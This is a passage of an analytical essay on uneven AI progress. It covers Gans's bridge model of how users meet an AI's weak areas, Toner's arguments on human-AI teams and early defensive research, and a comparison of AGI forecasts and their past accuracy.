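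This objection is hard to dismiss, because both simulations base their pace of automation on past machines. If AI learned new office tasks much faster than the computer industry automated its own work, it would remove weak links sooner, and growth in the same model would take off earlier. The model is therefore better evidence about how much the remaining gaps would limit growth than about how long they will last.

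### When users can't tell where AI is reliable

These calculations treat each task as one AI either can or can't do, but a person deciding whether to trust an answer often doesn't know which kind it is. The economist Joshua Gans studies this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He cites the 2023 "jagged frontier" study, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

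Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model can answer correctly, and between them it has to guess, so longer spans are more dangerous. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

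A person who will accept an average of up to 6 metres should therefore stay off this bridge, even though it seems safe by the engineer's figure of 5. Similarly, users meet a model's weak areas more often than you would expect from simply counting them.

Scaling is like adding pylons to the bridge. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres and reduce the average length of the span the walker is on to 3.4 metres. The bridge would be safe enough, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer spans.

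In the full version of the model, the pylons are placed at random, and users' average error is twice what it would be if the same number of pylons were evenly spaced. A benchmark with one question per span would make the AI look twice as reliable as users find it.

Let *R* be the average error a user can tolerate divided by the average error the AI makes. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should rely on the AI only if *R* is at least 1. If a developer raises *R* from 0.3 to 0.9, the average error falls by two-thirds, but this user still shouldn't rely on the AI and so gains nothing.

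A user who could see how uncertain each answer was would benefit much earlier. By Gans's formulas, when *R* is 0.5 this user would use the AI for about 35% of tasks and get about 18% of the benefit of a flawless model. A developer could therefore make a model more useful without making it more capable, by having it warn users or refuse to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Such warnings matter less as the model improves, because it gives fewer bad answers.

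The model is theoretical. It places all tasks along a line and assumes users bring tasks from every part of it, but real users learn to avoid the kinds of task that have gone badly. Gans shows that this learning can be slow when tasks differ in many ways. What users learn may also go out of date, because each new version of an AI model can be reliable on different tasks.

Users can tolerate less error when they can't easily catch mistakes, so AI may remain impractical for some jobs, such as giving patients medical advice, long after its average answer is better than a person's.

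### Teams, remote workers and the order of abilities

In her October 2025 talk, Toner described what she called a tentative implication of uneven progress. She suspects that AI will have transformed much else before it can serve as a "drop-in remote worker", able to take over any job a person does online without the employer changing anything. To be fully interchangeable with a person, the AI would need every ability the job requires, including the ones it acquires last.

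Companies can benefit from AI before its gaps close by giving it the parts of the work it does well and rearranging the rest around them. Toner expects large rewards for companies that do this quickly, and an advantage for new companies because they have fewer old procedures to change. This could shift economic and political power while AI's abilities are still uneven, and the people who gain that power would influence what happens next.

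Toner also thinks "centaurs", or teams of people and AI, may remain important for quite a long time because people can cover for AI's weak points. Such teams were once stronger than computers alone at chess, but they lost that advantage once the programs had no weaknesses left for people to cover. How long teams remain useful in other work will depend on how long AI's gaps last.

Many jobs may disappear even where teams last. If AI does 95% of the work almost instantly, one person can handle as much as 20 people did before. Unless customers want far more of the product, the employer will need fewer people. People may keep positions of authority for longer, and Toner wonders how their decisions will change if they increasingly take advice from AI.

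The order in which abilities arrive matters most when some of them are dangerous. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward. Rapid growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of tasks, but an attacker may need to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman at software and poor at everything else could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

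Toner therefore argues for working hard now on AI for safety research, cyberdefence and protection against biological threats. If progress is uneven, defensive abilities could arrive years after the abilities they are meant to counter, and early work might prevent that delay. Waiting for better models to do this work might make sense if AI were going to improve evenly. Toner also sees lasting human-AI teams as a good sign for AI control, an approach that uses some AI systems to monitor and restrict others that people can't fully trust.

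Her advice works only if effort can change the order. Developers have fixed many weaknesses quickly once they focused on them, but mostly where a computer could score the results. A computer can score attempts to find a flaw in a program, because an attack that works proves the flaw exists. It can't readily score judgments about whether a new AI system can be trusted, so the same effort might advance hacking much further than safety research. That is a reason to start safety research early, but its progress may still lag for some time.

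### Forecasts that count different things

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicts one of the earliest dates for broad human-level AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his "minimal AGI" as an AI agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

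So even on Legg's optimistic view, some gaps in cognitive work would last into the 2030s. AI has also not developed in the order his scale suggests. Leading models still miscounted coffee mugs while AI was helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an exceptional achievement.

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a much later forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers to a survey from April and May. The forecast was for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running it can't cost more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such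 a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates assume success this century, so they make success by a given year look more likely than the experts' estimates imply. The experts give an 80% chance of success this century and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

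Other forecasts concern a single kind of work. Mowshowitz notes that METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled led many people to expect faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

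| Forecast | What AI has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Be so good at AI research that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, full AGI | Cover the whole range of human cognition | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
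| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

These forecasts can all be right. AI might take over AI research in 2027, handle most everyday office tasks in 2028, and still fall short of good professionals in some occupations in the 2040s.

Requiring AI to reach a given standard in every occupation, rather than in half of them, could delay the date by years. Suppose AI reaches the standard in 400 occupations at different times, and the dates follow a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of five years. AI would reach the standard in half of the occupations by 2032. The last of 400 draws from a bell curve typically falls about three standard deviations above the average, so the last occupation would follow around 2047. With a standard deviation of two years,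 it would follow around 2038.

With the wider spread, two people who agreed about the whole course of AI could give dates 15 years apart because one was waiting for the typical occupation and the other for the last one. That would account for most of the two decades between Legg's date and the panel's, but the definition may not be the reason for the gap. The panel may expect slower progress, and its standard is also harder in other ways, since it compares AI with excellent professionals and limits the cost.

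A survey of 2,778 AI researchers provides better evidence that definitions matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the survey's median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but its date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The review attributes the 69-year gap to the time it takes to put AI to use. That seems a long time to adopt machines that are better at everything, so the wording of the questions probably influenced the answers too. A similar survey a year earlier had put the dates at 2060 and 2164, so neither forecast was stable.

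### How good is the forecasters' record?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

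The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

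The pattern is older than the latest models. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, language models did much better than participants had expected on three benchmarks, and superforecasters were again the furthest off, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median predictions for that year were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters predicted 40% and models scored 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters predicted 62% and models scored 82%. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, forecasters predicted 60% and models scored 72.6%. Computer use was one of AI's weak areas, so forecasters have sometimes underestimated progress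 in weak areas too.

Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The same forecasters could be far too cautious about mathematics and accurate about the economy because tests reward what AI does best, while economic output also depends on what it still does badly.

In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It came close to that in about 13 months instead of about five years, so progress was roughly five times as fast as he had expected. If the panel's experts are wrong by the same factor, the 24 years they expect would shrink to about five, and their median date would move from 2050 to 2031. If progress is only twice as fast as they expect, the date would be 2038.

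The fivefold correction comes from mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, but the panel's date depends on the last occupations to reach the standard. Those are likely to be ones where results are slow to appear, records are poor or good judges disagree. METR's finding of faster progress has the same limitation, since it covers well-specified tasks. The forecasting record is good reason to move the panel's date earlier, but we can't tell by how many years, because nobody has yet scored a comparable set of forecasts for negotiation, event planning or running a business.
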